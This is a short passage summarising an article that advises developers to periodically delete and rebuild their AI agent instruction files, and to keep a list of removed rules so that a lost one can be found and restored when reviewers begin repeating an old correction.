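*Audit your Agent files* (Osmani, 2026) describes guidance to delete agent instruction files every couple of months and rebuild only what matters. It says developers hesitate because they fear a sharp drop in quality and have no easy way to try the change and undo it. Restoring a file from version control takes one command, but noticing that the work has become worse is harder, because a missing rule may cause trouble in only one change out of fifty. A team that deletes its file should therefore keep a list of what it removed, so that when reviewers start repeating an old correction,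 they can tell which line to restore.
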